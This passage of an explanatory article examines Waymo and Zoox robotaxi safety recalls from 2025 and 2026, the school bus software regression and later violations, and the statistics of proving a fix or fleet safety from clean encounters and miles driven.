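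A federal judge has accepted part of this reasoning. *The Washington Post* had sued for access to Tesla's safety records. *Partial Judgment Granted To Tesla In FOIA Dispute Over Vehicle Safety Records* (Mealey's, 2026) reports that the judge allowed crash narratives and hardware and software versions to stay confidential, but was not convinced that releasing data on the ODD would cause harm. Outsiders may therefore learn whether a car crashed within its intended conditions, but without the software version they cannot tell whether it had the old detector or the updated one.

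## Robotaxi recalls from 2025 and 2026: defects found after deployment

Tesla expects customers to supervise FSD, but a driverless robotaxi has nobody at the wheel to correct its mistakes. Between May 2025 and July 2026, the robotaxi companies Waymo and Zoox filed safety recalls over five hazards that their cars had handled badly: gates and chains, stopped school buses, flooded roads, freeway construction zones and heavy smoke. None of the five filings gives a cause in the field provided for it, but most of the descriptions show whether the car failed to detect the hazard or detected it and responded wrongly.

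### How a software safety recall works

In the United States, a manufacturer that finds a safety defect must report it to NHTSA and correct it. That filing gives the number of vehicles with the defect, the danger, the sequence of events and the remedy. For an ordinary car, the manufacturer then notifies the owner, who usually takes the car to a dealer. Waymo and Zoox own all the vehicles in these filings, so they had no other owners to notify and installed the new software themselves.

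Waymo updated every affected car before it filed the reports on gates and school buses, so a software safety recall doesn't necessarily take cars off the road. It does put the defect and remedy on the public record, and NHTSA can later investigate whether the remedy worked.

| Hazard and filing date | Vehicles | Trigger | How the problem came to light | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gates and chains, May 2025 | 1,212 | 16 collisions | Waymo's own reviews and an NHTSA investigation | Software update |
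| School buses, December 2025 | 3,067 | Cars passed stopped buses | Waymo's monitoring, a media report and a school district's complaints | Software update |
| Flooded roads, May 2026 | 3,791 | One car did not stop for floodwater | Waymo's review of the event | Narrower ODD, with a final remedy to follow |
| Freeway construction, June 2026 | 3,871 | Cars entered closed ramps and lanes | Waymo's review of the events | Freeway restrictions, then a software update |
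| Heavy smoke, July 2026 | 105 | One car drove into a fire scene | Zoox's review of the event | Operating limits, then a software update |

### Failure to detect, or the wrong response

Waymo's cars hit chains, gates and similar barriers at least 16 times between December 2022 and December 2024, without injuring anyone. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), Waymo attributed the collisions to how the software detected the barrier or how it responded, but did not say which, as engineers would need to know. A thin chain produces few lidar points, so a detector could easily miss it, but a car might also detect a gate and wrongly treat the way as clear.

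Waymo said it was already working on the problem when NHTSA began investigating in May 2024. It finished updating the fleet on 26 December 2024 and said such collisions were much less likely afterwards. The last of the 16 collisions happened on 11 December, during the rollout, and Waymo did not say which version that car was running.

Zoox had a clearer detection failure. On 20 June 2026, one of its empty cars encountered heavy smoke hiding a fire scene that nobody had marked off with cones. The car drove into the scene, then braked hard and tried to steer away before it stopped. It reversed out with guidance from a remote employee. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), the software could fail to detect and respond to heavy smoke, and Zoox found no similar event in its records. With only 105 vehicles, the lack of similar events is weak evidence that such failures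 are rare.

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a speed limit of 40 mph (64 km/h). According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be impassable, slowed down and kept going. A better detector would have helped only if it had made the software more certain that the water was too deep.

In six events in Phoenix in April 2026, Waymo's cars did not recognise freeway ramp closure signs and drove past them into construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars handled closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area entered a construction zone by driving between the cones that closed off the next lane. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo said that these cars had failed to recognise the zone, had given too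 much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. The report is dated 2 July but is probably an updated version, because *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* (Miller, 2026) covered the recall on 22 June.

Waymo's filings on gates, floods and construction zones cover software going back to March 2022, so it seems the software had never handled these situations well. The school bus defect was a regression that Waymo traced to a single release.

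### Restricting the ODD as a remedy

Waymo narrowed its ODD on the day of the flood, using weather-related controls and map changes to keep cars off higher-speed roads when and where the flood risk was elevated. It was still developing the final remedy when it filed the safety recall in May.

Narrowing the ODD takes effect much faster than retraining a network and cannot introduce a regression into the driving software. But it only protects against hazards the company can predict. A weather forecast may identify a road that floods in heavy rain, but not one that floods on a dry day because a water main bursts. The car must then stop by itself, which the software failed to do.

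Waymo limited freeway driving again on 19 May to gain time for a software fix. It began installing the new software on 16 June and began to resume freeway service on 25 June. The software recognises construction zones better, gives them more priority over other hazards, and slows the car when it detects that the car may be in one. Zoox also acted before its software update was ready, by strengthening its measures for keeping cars away from active fires.

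### The school bus regression

In many US states, drivers must stop and wait while a school bus has its red lights flashing or its stop arm extended. Waymo had programmed its cars to do this, but also to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. The two aims can conflict when a car waits in front of a school bus.

The conflict caused no known trouble for a long time, until Waymo changed its method for predicting what other road users intend to do. After the change, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on to clear the road. The software had detected the bus, since the car was stopping or had stopped for it. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives the main dates.

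| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 August | Waymo releases the software with the new prediction method |
| Mid-September | Waymo deploys the release broadly |
| 22 September | First known event: a car slows to 5 mph for a school bus, then proceeds too early |
| October | Engineers investigate a rise in such events and find the cause |
| 30 October | Waymo decides on a hotfix, an urgent update outside the normal schedule |
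| 5–17 November | Waymo installs the hotfix on all affected cars |
| 2 December | Waymo's Safety Board decides on a safety recall |
| 10 December | Waymo files the safety recall |

Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations for this behaviour, all from between 25 September and 14 November, and of no collisions.

Waymo's own monitoring found the first known event, but the public learned of the problem through a media report from Atlanta, which led NHTSA to open an investigation on 17 October. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes a Waymo car that approached a bus from a side street and stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, near students who were getting off, and past the extended stop arm. This happened on 22 September, the same day as the first event Waymo found, but the descriptions differ enough that these may be two separate events.

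Object detection scores could not have revealed this regression. Tests of the prediction module alone might also have missed it, because a new method can predict most road users better and still misjudge the few who are waiting for children to board. The most direct check is a system-level test in which a bus keeps its stop arm out for, say, 40 seconds, and the car must remain stopped the whole time to pass the test. Both the old and the new software would have passed a test that ended as soon as the car stopped.

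Companies can also compare versions on the road by giving a release to part of the fleet first. This works well for frequent problems but can miss rare ones. Suppose a fleet meets 3,000 stopped school buses a week, a new release causes a violation in one encounter out of 500, and 5% of the cars have it. Those cars meet 150 buses a week and cause 0.3 violations on average, so there is a 41% chance of seeing none in three weeks. Once the whole fleet has the release, it causes about six a week. Waymo may have had even less data before its August release, because few school buses run during the summer holidays.

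### Violations after the hotfix

By 20 November 2025, the school district in Austin, Texas, which has cameras on its buses, had documented 19 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing them since the start of the school year. Five occurred in November, after Waymo said it had updated its software, according to KSL's *Probe reports Waymo self-driving cars illegally passed school buses 19 times*. Some of the five may have involved cars that had not yet received the update, which did not reach the whole fleet until 17 November.

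The district asked Waymo to stop driving near schools when students were being picked up or dropped off. This would have temporarily restricted the ODD, like the later restrictions for floods and freeways. On 24 November, the head of NHTSA's defects office emailed Waymo to ask whether it would comply with the district's request and whether it planned a safety recall (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo announced the recall on 5 December but declined to suspend service, saying its software fixes were sufficient (Axios, 2025, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*).

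Waymo tested its software on the district's buses that December, but the violations continued. By mid-January the district had counted 24, according to Ekbatani (2026), in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*.

The NTSB examined one of these later cases, from 12 January 2026, in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). An empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for an oncoming school bus. It then queried a remote assistance agent in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The agent answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms while students were boarding.

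In this case, the software could not classify the signals with confidence and relied on a remote agent who gave the wrong answer, whereas in the safety recall the software determined that the car was blocking the bus. Changing the priority rules would not prevent this failure, and neither would a simulation in which the remote agent always answers correctly. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause. It later added a violation from 25 March to its investigation, according to Talk 1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*.

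On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents. The agency wrote that it had identified "a large number" of incidents, most of them after 17 November 2025, the date Waymo reported the remedy complete. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

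Waymo says it has made significant improvements around school buses and has received no citations since March. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) quotes this statement and notes that NHTSA is keeping the total number of incidents confidential. A recall query is not a finding that the remedy failed. NHTSA had recorded no further activity by early December 2026.

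The hotfix did not end the violations, but it may have considerably reduced the rate per encounter, even though most incidents came after it. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months, while the period after the hotfix lasted almost a year, including roughly eight months of school. The fleet also drove more as time went on. NHTSA put its distance at about two million miles a week in October 2025, and Waymo's published totals imply nearly four million a week in the spring of 2026.

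Waymo's count of citations is weak evidence to the contrary. A car can pass a school bus illegally without receiving a citation, as in the first known event, and few school buses run between June and August. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, points out that most reports came from Austin because its buses have enforcement cameras, while reports from Atlanta depended on someone witnessing a violation.

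### How many clean encounters would support a fix?

To judge the remedy, NHTSA needs to know how often Waymo's vehicles encounter stopped school buses, as well as how many violations they commit. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), it asked Waymo for the number of these encounters for each vehicle. No such count is public, but Waymo's safety chief said the fleet handles thousands of school bus encounters a week (Blad, 2026, *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*).

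Suppose a car fails in a share p of encounters and the encounters are independent. The chance of n encounters without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.0. To show that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, a company needs about 3,000 encounters without a failure. If one failure occurs, the bound rises to about 4.7/n and the company needs about 4,700 encounters.

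At 3,000 encounters a week, a single week without a violation would be enough to show a failure rate below 1 in 1,000. But a rate of 1 in 1,000 would still mean three violations a week, which no school district is likely to accept. To show a rate below 1 in 100,000, or about one violation every 33 weeks, Waymo would need 300,000 encounters without a violation. That would take 100 weeks of school, or more than two and a half school years.

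Waymo will change its software many times in that period. Strictly, the count should restart with every release, because the formula assumes a constant failure rate. The August release altered the cars' behaviour around school buses through a change to prediction that was not specifically about buses, which weakens the argument that most releases leave that behaviour alone.

The evidence is even weaker for unusual encounters. If only 1% of encounters involve a car approaching from a side street, as in Atlanta, 3,000 clean encounters include about 30 of them, and the upper bound for that situation is around 10%. The encounters are also not independent, since the same buses stop at the same places every school day. A hundred clean passes at one well-lit stop are weak evidence about a stop around a bend. System-level tests can add more of these rare cases, provided the simulator represents the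 bus, its lights and the remote agent realistically.

### The mileage argument

The same formula underlies a well-known argument about testing on public roads. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, started from the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that a self-driving fleet's rate is no higher, the fleet would have to drive

3 / (1.09 / 100,000,000) ≈ 275 million miles

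without a single death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years. If deaths do occur, the distance grows quickly. Estimating the rate to within 20% takes about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove safety by test driving alone before they put cars into service.

Large fleets have weakened this argument in practice. At nearly four million miles a week, Waymo covers 275 million miles in less than a year and a half. But it drives those miles after deployment, when the public is already exposed to the risk, and with many versions of the software.

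Koopman applies this objection to the school bus case. He argues that if the violations were new in the autumn of 2025, Waymo drove its earlier safe miles with different software, so those miles did not predict how the new version would behave around buses. Waymo stated in its filing that the behaviour appeared only with the August release, which supports his premise. The earlier miles are still evidence about the parts of the software that stayed the same, but outsiders cannot tell which parts those are.

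### Waymo's crash record

Injuries are much more common than deaths, so the same number of miles supports firmer conclusions about them. Waymo's latest comparison covers more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 in Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco. The company reports 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 82%, and 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death. It counts crashes regardless of who was at fault.

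These figures imply that Waymo had about 185 injury crashes, against an expected 1,026 for human drivers. The difference is far too large to be due to chance. The figure for serious crashes is less precise. In the data through March 2026, Waymo reported 94% fewer serious crashes, a reduction of 47, which implies about three instead of 50. With so few crashes, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about 82% to 99%, even if the human benchmark is exactly right.

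Waymo produces the comparison itself, although Quartz (2026) notes that the research has been peer reviewed and that the company reports its crashes to federal authorities. Quartz also cites analysts who point out that the cars drive only on urban roads Waymo has mapped in advance. Waymo uses human benchmarks for surface streets, so the comparison provides little evidence about freeways, where the construction-zone events took place. Austin and Atlanta, where the reported school bus violations occurred, accounted for less than a tenth of the miles through March 2026.

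A fleet with a low crash rate can still have a specific defect. The school bus violations in Waymo's filing caused no collisions, so they do not appear in the crash figures. Even if some had caused injuries, the average would barely have changed. Twelve citations in seven weeks, at two million miles a week, amount to about one per 1.2 million miles. If one in a hundred such violations injured a child, 270 million miles would include about two of these crashes. Waymo's total would rise from 185 to 187, and the reduction would still round to 82%.

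Waymo says its cars are safer than human drivers around school buses. Koopman rejects this claim in *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, and his back-of-the-envelope estimate elsewhere is that the cars commit perhaps ten times as many school bus violations as human drivers. Nobody can check this estimate properly without the number of encounters with school buses. Human drivers commit these violations too, and on 12 January five of them passed the same bus in Austin as the Waymo car did.

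Mistakes also spread differently in a robotaxi fleet than among human drivers. The August release put the same fault in about 3,000 cars, whereas one driver's bad habit affects only one. Waymo could also correct the fault across the fleet within two weeks, faster than that many human drivers could be retrained. Koopman argues that a person with dozens of such violations would probably have lost their licence, and that regulators should consider a similar points system for driverless fleets.

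Waymo could have kept its cars away from Austin's school buses for a few hours a day while it worked on the software, much as it later kept them away from roads that might flood. A reader of his article replies that a few rare weaknesses may be acceptable if far fewer people are killed or injured overall, but that argument would be strong only if the choice were between Waymo's cars as they are and human drivers.
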